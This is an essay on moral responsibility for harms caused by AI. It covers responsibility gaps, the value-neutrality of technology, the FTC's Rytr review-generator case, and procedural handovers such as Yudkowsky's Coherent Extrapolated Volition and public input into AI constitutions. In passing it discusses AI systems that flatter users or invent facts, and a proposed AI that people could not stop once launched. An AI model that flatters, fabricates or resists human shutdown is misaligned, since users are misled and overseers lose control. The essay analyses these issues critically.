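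Danaher thinks that building a highly autonomous machine that could do harm is not reckless in itself. He argues that people don't treat the makers of other useful devices as reckless, and that it would be unfair to punish designers for behaviour they couldn't reasonably have expected.

He is right that tracing doesn't always end in blame, but it often does. The company in the triage case should have realised that tired nurses close alerts for many reasons, and that a program that treats every closed alert as a false alarm will learn the wrong lesson. It could have prevented the threshold from rising above 5 percent without a doctor's approval. Selling the program without such a limit was a blameworthy mistake, and the woman's death was a foreseeable result.

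Now suppose the company did set a limit, tested the program for a year, warned its customers and showed that it saved more patients than the old version. An unusual combination of faults then causes a death. The death can be traced to a decision to release the program, but that decision was reasonable, even in hindsight. No one is to blame, as in the case of the technician whose vehicle was lost in the sandstorm. Sparrow answers that isolated accidents are tolerable, but a weapon is not if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for its killings. The size of the gap therefore depends on how often harm still occurs after everyone has taken proper care, which none of these arguments can settle in advance.

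### Owing an answer without being at fault

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he treats moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new kinds of technology. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues more cautiously that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. Flexibility helps most with forms of responsibility that don't depend on fault, since people can always ask a company for its reasons. It helps less with blame, because if a careful engineer doesn't deserve punishment, changing how people respond to her won't make her deserve it.

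Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI leaves too many people responsible, not too few. He uses "responsible" to mean answerable. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

Kiener's model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if they already know that he did. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, disagree, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgment the driver made.

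Kiener then gives a case in which Carol designs a self-driving car that speeds up when the road looks clear. Its sensors sometimes mistake a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, because one person's involvement does not excuse the other. The same goes for testers, safety consultants and managers who contributed. But no one can call all of them to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

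This second problem seems manageable. Kiener accepts that those who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. The dead woman's family could reasonably start with the company that wrote the learning rule.

A more serious objection is that answerability doesn't supply the blame that Matthias and Danaher found missing. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is both absent and needed. The movements of the planets leave no such gap, for example, because no one needs to be responsible for them. If everyone involved in a harm gave a proper answer for it, he doubts that people would still need to blame anyone, unless the answers revealed a fault. Danaher's evidence about the desire to punish makes this seem optimistic. But if Kiener is right about answerability, "the threshold rose during operation" can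 be accurate and still be a poor answer to give the family, because it treats the death as something that merely happened, which the lorry driver must not do.

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, also accepts that designers may be blameless, and asks what they still owe. When a small child pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, the parents should apologise and help clean up, although they didn't do it. Goetze explains this by *moral entanglement*. When it is unclear how far a person's agency extends into what someone or something else does, that person has reason to take responsibility for it. Designers are entangled with a learning system because they choose its training data and the rewards that shape it, and decide when it has learned enough. If it causes harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, help the victims and repair the system. They can also take some credit when it does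 good.

Goetze prefers this to imposing strict liability or enforcing professional codes, which would give the public someone to hold accountable without explaining why designers ought to accept that role. On his own explanation, the duty is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, as parenthood usually does. An engineer who regards the triage program as just another job might then owe the family less than a colleague who is proud of it, which seems backwards. Basing the duty on how much each of them shaped the program would avoid this problem.

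### Is the gap a mirage?

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues on technical grounds that the responsibility gap is "a mirage". Sarma holds that an agent must be able to treat some limits as absolute and to stop when it is about to cross one. Language models trained on human ratings can do neither, Sarma argues, because the training combines every value into a single score. If accuracy scores 100 points and pleasing the user scores 101, the system will give up accuracy. Sarma concludes that such a system is an instrument and can't bear responsibility, so all of it remains with designers, deployers and operators.

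The technical premise is open to doubt. Training uses a score to shape a language model, but the finished model doesn't normally calculate that score before each reply. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as a sailor isn't responsible for a storm's damage merely because the storm can't be. Matthias never relied on machines being responsible, and Sparrow expressly denied that they would be for the foreseeable future. Both found a gap because they thought that people, too, lacked the control that responsibility requires.

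Sarma's better argument is that certain failures are predictable. If the way companies train these models regularly produces invented facts and flattery, designers can't claim to be surprised by them, so they meet the knowledge condition for at least those kinds of harm. Sarma reaches this conclusion by insisting that an AI system is only an optimization process. That description seems to excuse designers on Matthias's view but is a reason to hold them responsible here, which suggests that the description alone doesn't determine whether they are responsible.

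### Making the AI a legal person

Another way to fill a gap is to make the AI itself answer for the harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes giving some AI agents selected legal duties without all the rights of a human, and without deciding whether they are conscious. It describes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it harms someone, there may be no person to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem by allowing a court to arrest a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court might likewise seize an agent's money or shut down its software.

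That could compensate a victim who would otherwise get nothing. The main objection is that it may let people escape responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that proposals for "electronic personhood" can underrate the importance of keeping people morally responsible for what AI does. Arresting a ship works partly because its owner loses something valuable and has a reason to be more careful next time. If an AI agent's maker can be found, holding the agent liable instead would remove the maker's reason to be careful. A court could empty the triage program's bank account, and the company could still sell the same learning rule to other hospitals.

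## The view that the system is neutral and its users are responsible

When someone uses an AI system to commit fraud, the fraudster is the obvious person to blame. Many engineers and executives generalize from such cases, holding that technology is neither good nor bad and that only its uses can be judged morally. Philosophers call this the *value-neutrality thesis*. On this view, describing an AI as a mere process is accurate, and whoever started the process is responsible for the results.

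People usually state the thesis as if it were obvious, as Heyndels points out in *Technology and Neutrality* (2023). The mathematician Hannah Fry, for example, wrote that "no object or algorithm is ever either good or evil in itself". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US senators in 2025 that his company wants to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool" (quoted in Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, 2025).

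Others defend a milder version. In 2017 Francine Berman and Vinton Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, wrote that technologies have no ethics. The ethics committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, objected that people build ethical decisions into every system. In their reply, printed in *Technologies Do Have Ethics* (Communications of the ACM), Berman and Cerf conceded that some technologies have an ethical element, but maintained that many, including the internet, are "sufficiently neutral" for people to use or abuse them regardless of what their developers intended.

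### Looking for values in a bridge

The philosopher Joseph Pitt gave the thesis its fullest defence in a 2014 paper named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* quotes his claim that technological artifacts "do not have, have embedded in them, or contain values". Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. He argues that if an artifact contained a value, people should be able to find it there.

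Pitt's test case is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. The planner Robert Moses allegedly had them built low to keep out buses and the Black New Yorkers who would have ridden them to the beach, though historians dispute the story. Pitt argues that a drawing of such a bridge shows only measurements, and that nothing in it marks the height of the overpass as a human value any more than the depth of the roadbed. He also objects on moral grounds to saying that machines have values, because people could then blame a machine for what they chose to do with it.

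Miller replies that artifacts can embody values that most people never notice. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from lying down, but a passer-by may see only armrests. Investigators can uncover such values by asking why a feature is there. Miller proposes that an artifact embodies a value when three things are true:

- It has a function that is value-laden, such as keeping people from sleeping.
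- It needs certain physical features to perform that function well.
- Those features have no other reasonable justification.

If the bars also help older people stand up, the test is inconclusive. Miller offers it only as a sufficient condition and thinks artifacts that fail it can still embody values. One example is a Hewlett-Packard camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's.

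Pitt accepts that engineers who choose a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling must weigh cost against safety when they decide how sure they need to be that it is safe. His fallback is that this shows only that human decisions involve values, which he thinks is trivial. Miller answers that a decision built into concrete or software can outlast the people who made it. On the traditional account, Moses's bridges kept buses out long after public attitudes to segregation had changed.

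Heyndels also rejects the thesis but finds much of Miller's case against Pitt unconvincing. People may be able to find a value they rarely notice, so the bench example does not refute Pitt's demand that values be findable. Heyndels thinks Pitt goes wrong earlier, by treating a bridge as a mere physical object. Artifacts also have functions, which is why a car can malfunction. Historians and sociologists can establish those functions through ordinary research into what the designers intended, how people use the artifact and how it affects them. Researchers can study the camera's effect on Black users in this way even if nobody at Hewlett-Packard intended it, and Heyndels adds that designers can be culpable for not knowing about such effects.

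Heyndels has the better argument because it focuses on the evidence that would settle the matter rather than on the drawing. But it refutes only the claim that no artifact can embody a value. Heyndels allows that many artifacts may be neutral, so each AI system needs its own investigation.

Even if Pitt is right that technology is neutral, designers can still be responsible for harm, because he locates values in people's decisions and designers make decisions too. If a ceiling falls because its engineers accepted too little evidence that it was safe, they are to blame even if the concrete is neutral. Miller notes that arms companies have used the neutrality of their products to avoid responsibility, so claims of neutrality can also serve as excuses. Defenders of neutrality who hold only the user responsible must also show that the user chose the harmful purpose and that the maker could not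 reasonably have been expected to foresee or prevent it.

### The argument from misuse

That addition is plausible for many general-purpose tools. People can use a word processor to write a love letter or a ransom note. The company sells the same program to both writers, does not know what either is writing, and had no part in the decision to kidnap anyone. If it were held responsible for every ransom note, it would have to read its customers' letters or stop selling the program, and its many honest customers would lose a useful tool. In an essay for the IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher observes that the neutrality thesis favours open innovation for this reason, though he notes that it has many critics.

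A careful legal version of the argument comes from a dispute over Rytr, an AI writing service with more than 40 functions, one of which drafted product reviews. A customer picked a tone, such as "convincing" or "critical", typed a few words and received up to three drafts. A subscription for unlimited text cost $29 a month. In one session described in the FTC's *Complaint*, a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the program wrote a review in the voice of a delighted owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat.

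The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, brought the case in September 2024, accusing Rytr of giving others the means to deceive consumers. It said the review function had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, so no court tested the evidence. The final order barred Rytr from selling any review-writing service for 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

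Two of the five commissioners dissented. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the law had traditionally held two kinds of supplier liable. Some sold things that were deceptive in themselves or useful only for breaking the law, such as clothes falsely labelled as wool or punch boards made for illegal lotteries. Others, such as the organisers of a pyramid scheme, supplied misleading sales material for someone else to repeat. Ferguson argued that Rytr had done neither, since an honest customer could use its tool to draft an accurate review. He wrote that if the possibility of misuse were enough, the makers of pencils, paper and printers would be breaking the law too. He also pointed out that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr.

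Ferguson accepted that a toolmaker breaks the law if it supplies a product with both lawful and unlawful uses and "knows, or has reason to know" that the customer will use it to deceive. In one precedent he cited, a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to another firm, knew that the firm was misleading buyers about who had made its clocks, and did nothing. The court held the clockmaker liable. Later in the dissent, however, Ferguson said that the government must at least show that the company "knew" it was taking part in someone else's deception. Under this second test, a company that ignored obvious warning signs might escape liability because it could truthfully say that it didn't know what its customers were doing, even though it had reason to know.

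The other dissenter, Holyoak, called Rytr's product a "neutral drafting tool" in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). The phrase is close to the "neutral tools" of American law on online platforms. She stressed that users set the tone and decided whether to post anything. She also saw a benefit in details the user had not supplied. For example, a dog owner who reads a draft about shedding might remember that the shampoo made the shedding worse, and say so.

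Replying to critics that December, the FTC majority denied having concluded that every company offering to generate reviews breaks the law (FTC, 2024). It said its case rested on how many detailed reviews Rytr's customers could produce from minimal input, and on how many some customers had produced.

A year later, in December 2025, the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, as Bloomberg Law reported in *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). By then Ferguson had become chairman, and the White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and the one other commissioner named in it largely adopted the reasoning of the dissents. They found that the complaint had never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using the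 reviews to deceive anyone. Rytr consented to the reversal. The commissioners based it on a new reading of the same complaint, and again no court ruled on it.

### What the toolmaker could foresee and prevent

Rytr's records contained warning signs. According to the FTC, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services, far more than any one customer could write from experience. Another had produced more than 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. Holyoak's defence suits a dog owner who edits one draft, but it is hard to extend to someone generating more than 1,200 reviews a day.

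Ferguson's comparison with pencils also fails in this case. A pencil maker never learns what its customers write, while Rytr kept records of what its customers generated. The user who typed "dog shampoo" may have wanted a fake review, but the program supplied nearly every claim in it, including the dog's shinier coat, which a pencil cannot do. Rytr's designers had decided what the program would do when a customer gave it almost no information, and they could have had it ask what the customer had actually experienced.

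In 2025 the commission objected that large numbers of drafts don't prove that anyone published them. That is a fair criticism of a legal complaint, which has to allege the facts that make up a violation. Rytr can also be criticised only for running a risk, since the FTC never showed that a particular shopper was deceived. But a company can have a moral reason to look into its customers' behaviour well before it has proof of fraud. If Rytr saw these figures and carried on as before, it met the knowledge condition for the kind of harm the FTC feared.

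Rytr could also have acted without giving up the product. A monthly limit on reviews, for example, would have inconvenienced very few honest customers. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups asked the FTC to make Rytr restrict prompts clearly written to produce reviews in bulk, but the FTC thought its ban was broad enough. The misuse argument is persuasive against banning a useful tool, as the FTC did, but it doesn't excuse a company for refusing an easy precaution.

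Product liability law has long dealt with the same question. LSU Law recounts a series of cases about an anaesthesia machine whose connectors could be reversed, with fatal results. The manufacturer argued that it had designed the machine for experts, who were responsible for assembling it correctly, but it lost because the jury decided that it could not rely on the anaesthetist to do so. *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* (2012) discusses how to encourage reasonable spending on safety without punishing manufacturers for failing to achieve the impossible. In the design cases it considers, the injured person tries to show that an alternative design would have prevented or reduced the injury.

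Fraud is harder to prevent than a slip in an operating theatre. A connector that fits only one way permanently prevents the mistake, whereas a fraudster who reaches Rytr's monthly limit can open another account or try a competitor. Because precautions against deliberate misuse achieve less, it is reasonable to expect less of the toolmaker. The fraudster is also far more to blame than the anaesthetist, though the company may still be at fault.

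### Where the view fits

The neutrality view fits a compiler well. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run, and it handles a game and a virus the same way. Its makers usually don't see the code and have no simple way to check what a program is for. The author of the virus is responsible for it. The compiler's makers would still be responsible for a faulty translation, such as one that dropped a safety check the programmer had written.

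The neutrality view fits a general chatbot less well. Someone who asks it for a scam letter has supplied the purpose, as the view requires. But the chatbot's company can train it to refuse and can watch for customers who keep trying, so the company shares responsibility if it takes no reasonable steps. Other harms involve no misuse, as when someone asks an honest question and gets a confident, false answer. Maitra and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45 percent of the time. They argue that a small notice telling users to check important information shifts the work of verification onto users. They accept that courts were right to penalise lawyers who cited false information from AI. Lawyers have a duty to check such information and the means to do so, while a teenager confiding in a companion app has neither.

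This view fits less well as systems do more on their own. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, compare AI agents that test computer defences with older tools. An older tool had a known set of actions, a target chosen by its operator, and users with the skill to run it. An agent's makers can't say in advance what it will do, how far its effects will spread or who will use it. The user sets a goal but may neither choose nor understand the steps. Requiring a person to approve each step can prevent honest mistakes but not deliberate attacks, because a malicious user will approve them.

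The view applies least well when a company sells a system for a single decision. The software company in the hospital case chose both the purpose of its triage program and the 5 percent threshold, and the nurse used the program exactly as the company intended. If the hospital had instead used the risk scores to decide which patients to bill first, that would have been misuse, and the hospital would have been responsible for it.

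## The view that a fair procedure can relieve its builders of responsibility for results

A company can admit that it designed a system but deny responsibility for a particular result by arguing that the system reached it through a fair procedure. The organiser of a raffle chooses the prize and sells the tickets, but no one blames her if the richest family in town wins. Some proposals for AI apply this reasoning to much higher stakes. The builders would set up a fair way of finding out what people want, and the system would act on the answer. If that worked, the builders could legitimately defend a result by saying that the process decided it.

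### When fairness settles the result

The political philosopher John Rawls explained when a procedure can make its own results fair. *Procedural justice* (2014), an entry in a reference work on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, sets out his examples. When two people share a cake, each should get half, and letting one cut and the other choose gives both at least half by their own estimate. A criminal trial also has a right result, which is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no set of rules always achieves it. Rawls called a lottery a case of *pure procedural justice* because no particular winner is the right one, and the result is fair whoever wins if every ticket had an equal chance.

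Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed left and two patients who need it equally, and its program picks one of them at random. The other patient dies. If the draw was fair, her family can't say the bed should have gone to her. They can still ask whether the two patients were really equally ill, why the hospital had only one bed, and why it drew lots instead of treating whoever came first. People decided these matters before the draw, so its fairness doesn't justify what they decided.

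The man with sepsis, by contrast, needed a doctor whatever the program showed. Even if the company had chosen its 5 percent threshold after a wide and fair consultation, "low risk" would have been the wrong label for him, just as a guilty verdict is wrong for an innocent defendant. The consultation might show that the engineers don't deserve blame, but it couldn't make the result right. Anyone who relies on pure procedural justice therefore has to show that there is no way to tell a right result from a wrong one apart from the procedure itself.

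### An AI that works out what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a procedure for an AI far more capable than any human. He illustrates it with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. The AI would similarly work out what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had developed further together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed.

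In Yudkowsky's first sketch, a strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes proved too hard to predict, it would wait, call a programmer or shut down. By the time he finished the essay, Yudkowsky had made some of these rules optional. He wanted the first version of the procedure mainly to determine what procedure people would prefer, and then to rewrite or replace itself accordingly.

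Yudkowsky thought that "AI" was a misleading name for such a system and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He used this process description to warn designers that the system would lack the human understanding that fills the gaps in an instruction, not to hide their role. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He also insisted that the process was something a human conceived and humans implemented, not a god, and that its output would have "no moral authority".

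One of his aims was to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". He wrote that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who don't deserve a bigger vote than anyone else. To test his plan, he imagined members of al-Qaeda building the AI and asked what advice he would give them. He couldn't tell them to build in his values, because they would refuse, just as he would refuse to build in theirs. But each side might advise the other to distrust its present opinions and to include the whole world in the calculation. This is a good argument that the plan is fairer than programming in one group's morality, but it doesn't show that the builders would have no influence.

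### Stopping the system without steering it

Yudkowsky gave the programmers "an unalterable duty not to tinker" with the system once it was running, because adjusting the output to their taste would amount to taking over the world. They could still refuse to go on: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He considered appointing a *Last Judge*, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would review the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the answer was no, the programmers could try a different design, but he thought they should have about three attempts, because trying sixteen designs in search of one they liked would be rigging the result.

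He measured this influence in bits. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a free choice among three designs carries about 1.6 (the base-2 logarithm of 3). Bits are a good measure of how finely someone can control an outcome, but they don't track responsibility well, because the Last Judge's single bit could decide whether billions of people lived under the system. A judge who saw a horrifying outcome and said yes would be responsible for allowing it, even without choosing any of its details.

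Yudkowsky still expected the programmers' choices to make huge differences. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote. One reader, Samantha Atkins, objected that the AI would be a solution from outside humanity even if it was called an optimizing process. He replied that people could "go ahead and assign the moral responsibility for the fix" to his organisation, the Singularity Institute, and its donors, because they were humans who intended the world's problems to be fixed. But he said responsibility for the system's specific choices would be "hard to track down" until people could vote directly, because perhaps no individual had intended them.

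The distinction is sound within limits. The engineers in the hospital case also chose the rule but not the man's rating. But builders may have accepted the risk of an outcome even if no one can trace it to an individual's intention. Yudkowsky foresaw that 80 percent of humanity's extrapolated wishes might favour taking all influence away from the other 20 percent. He called this "a real possibility" but still declined to write in a bill of rights, because he thought that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong. That may be a good reason, but if the 20 percent did lose their say, he would still have chosen to leave them unprotected.

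Yudkowsky's answer to Atkins also concerned only the benefits. If the donors can take responsibility for the good the system does because they intended it, they must also answer for the harm they knew it might do. He seems to accept this, since he writes at the start of the essay that being ethically required to do something "does not absolve me of the consequence".

### Whose wishes count, and how they combine

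The procedure needs a list of people before it can begin, so it can't produce the first list. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on the AI alignment website Arbital, defends counting every living human and no one else. It leaves animals to the humans who care about them. It argues that humans who knew more would want to protect animals if doing so is right, whereas the extrapolated wishes of a wasp or a wolf might be appalling. It excludes the dead partly because they can't withdraw their support or complain. It includes young children and people in uncontacted tribes, although they can't complain either, because ignoring the powerless would be unkind and because they will live in the future that the AI shapes.

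These reasons don't fit together well. Many animals will live in that future too, and they are as powerless as any infant. A defender can reply that the line around living humans is the one most people would accept without much objection, and that may be true. But then the builders have drawn it to win political support, and they should have to defend that reason themselves, because the fairness of the later steps doesn't justify it.

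A commenter on Arbital argues that there is no obvious way to decide whom to count or how much weight to give them. One person might want equal weight for everyone alive, another for everyone who has ever lived, another for future generations, and a rich person might want weight in proportion to present influence. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the power of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, which makes them a poor way to avoid conflict with those groups. But the risk of conflict doesn't give powerful people a better claim to extra weight.

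The method of combining wishes matters as much as the list, just as changing the voting rule can change who wins an election. One suggestion was to have representatives of different views bargain. If they failed to agree, a lottery would make one person dictator, with an equal chance for everyone. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good. For the other 99 percent, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them, so the 1 percent could demand everything in return for giving up their chance in the lottery.

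Every ticket in this lottery has the same chance, but almost no one would call the resulting bargain fair. Pure procedural justice doesn't apply, because people can judge a future in which 1 percent take everything without asking how it came about. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was decisive against that starting point. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to build the system.

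Arbital also considers what to do if 90 percent of people turn out to be "selfish bastards" who would approve of enslaving artificial minds. It suggests extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately, weighted by how much each contributed, and letting them approve or reject the result for everyone. If they reject it, the system tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would override others if given unchecked power. If they reject that too, the system shuts down. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it gives the people behind the project a veto that nobody else has, which makes them responsible for whatever they let through.

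### Asking the public to write the rules

No one has built Yudkowsky's system, but AI companies have tried the more modest step of asking living people what rules a chatbot should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The two organisations recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result, using a method in which a written list of principles, called a constitution, guides training.

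The researchers made many of the decisions that shaped this constitution. They admitted only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because their pilots without this filter drew too much spam. They started the discussion with 21 statements of their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The removed statements included duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, as well as "The AI should report illegal activity", which was removed because the model had no means of doing so.

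To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns, then multiplied the estimated shares of each group that agreed with a statement. A rule supported by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would score 0.72. This method protects a minority from being outvoted by a large majority. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that training would work and they could compare the two models. The cut-off was 0.723, so the rule in the example would have narrowly missed it. They acknowledged that there was no "true" number of ideas to aim for.

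Rewording could also change what a rule required and of whom. One participant wrote that "AI should only be used as a tool for good", which is a demand on the people who use AI. The researchers merged it with two similar statements, and in the final constitution it became an instruction to the model to choose the response "most oriented towards the good". Nobody seems to have intended this change, and the training method needed instructions of that form, but it was still a choice that the participants didn't make.

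The experiment did give the public some influence. About half the concepts in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the model trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories tested, and did about as well at language and mathematics. Its answers were slightly less representative of Americans' political opinions, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. They were careful not to claim to have found the will of the American public.

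OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried a different approach with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each prompt in a set and explained their preferences. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI noted that this figure partly reflects how the model interpreted the Spec. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

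Researchers and another AI model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company revised its guidance on political content but held back on political content tailored to particular audiences and on erotica for adults. It had reasons to hesitate, since a person ranking one political message can't see what would happen if someone sent a million of them, and participants judged erotica without having to weigh the safety of children. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals. It also said it would be less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules, which restrict users most, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

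More recently, developers have consulted more widely but kept the final decision. When Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026, it asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments (Anthropic, *Claude's new constitution*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that two of the fifteen outside reviewers named were Catholic clergy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. That credit is generous, but it can't move responsibility to the models, since Anthropic trained them and decided which of their comments to use.

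Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that the company has since held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes "might inform" the constitution. One conversation, about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments, and misbehaviour fell in several internal tests. The company also asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Daniela Amodei reports that many hoped for more time for life outside work, which doesn't settle what Claude should refuse to do.

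On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports the company as saying that it writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users give instructions within those boundaries. OpenAI is therefore candid about being in charge. Listening to the public may help a company write better rules for itself, but the company remains responsible for them.

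### When a handover could work

People sometimes take over responsibility for a procedure from its designers. Suppose the residents of a city vote to allocate 100 subsidised flats by lottery. The council publishes the rules on who may enter, a software firm writes the program that draws the names, and residents can change the rules or cancel the draw. A family that loses has no complaint against the firm unless the program was faulty. If the rules shut the family out unfairly, its complaint is against the council and the voters, who adopted the rules and knowingly accepted responsibility for them.

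The first requirement is that the people affected authorise the procedure. A prediction that they would agree is not enough. Yudkowsky says that no one should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred is protesting. He thinks an AI could need different precautions, since it might predict Fred's wishes far better than a politician can. Better predictions would make Fred more likely to get what he would want, but he still wouldn't have agreed to anything. Yudkowsky's best reply is that his system would provide "emergency first aid" to a civilisation in danger. Doctors treat unconscious patients according to what the patients would probably want, but the doctors are still responsible for the treatment.

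Authorisation also means little if people can't see what they are authorising. The builders have to publish whose answers they counted, how they combined them and what they threw out. Because Huang and colleagues published their data and showed how they merged statements, anyone can find out what happened to the rule about using AI as a tool for good and object to how it was handled.

Finally, the people affected need the power to revise the procedure or stop it. If only the builders can do so, they keep control and are responsible for what they allow to continue, and if no one can, the builders are responsible for having made the procedure irreversible. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to set the AI "irrevocably in motion" at some point. After that, the system would change course if it predicted that people would object, but people could not stop it themselves.

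| Condition | Yudkowsky's proposal | Anthropic's experiment | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the people affected authorise it? | No. The AI would infer what they would want. | Participants voted on individual statements but not on the finished constitution. | Participants ranked answers but did not approve the changes. |
| Are the choices public? | The aims and doubts are, but there is no working design. | Yes, including the votes, the cut-off and both constitutions. | The data and methods are, but the deciding review was internal. |
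| Who could revise or stop it? | The builders or a Last Judge before launch, and then only the system itself | The researchers and Anthropic | OpenAI |

Meeting all three conditions would still not cover everyone. The residents can accept the risk of losing their own lottery, but not risks on behalf of a neighbouring town that had no vote. An open vote to bar an ethnic minority from the draw would not make the exclusion fair either, and a firm that knowingly wrote such a rule into the program would share the blame with the residents.

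## Do specifications contain value choices that a neutral description hides?

A rule that bars an ethnic minority from a housing lottery is plainly a choice about whose interests count. Most parts of a specification look more like technical details, such as a cut-off or a formula for adding up votes. One can test whether such a detail favours some people over others by changing only that detail and seeing whether different people gain or lose.

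In the hospital case, a threshold of 3 percent instead of 5 would have saved the man with sepsis. It would also have sent more patients to the doctor, so others would have waited longer. Whoever set the threshold decided, knowingly or not, how to divide the doctor's time among patients. Other design choices, such as the colour of the company's logo on the screen, involve no such trade-off.

A positive result doesn't show that the designers chose badly. The test can also miss choices that affect everyone alike, such as how much privacy all patients give up. But it avoids the dispute over value-neutrality, because it works whether the value is in the program or only in the people who wrote it.

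### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to find them. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Its designers had it predict each patient's health care costs, which seems reasonable because sicker patients usually have higher costs. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients given the same score.

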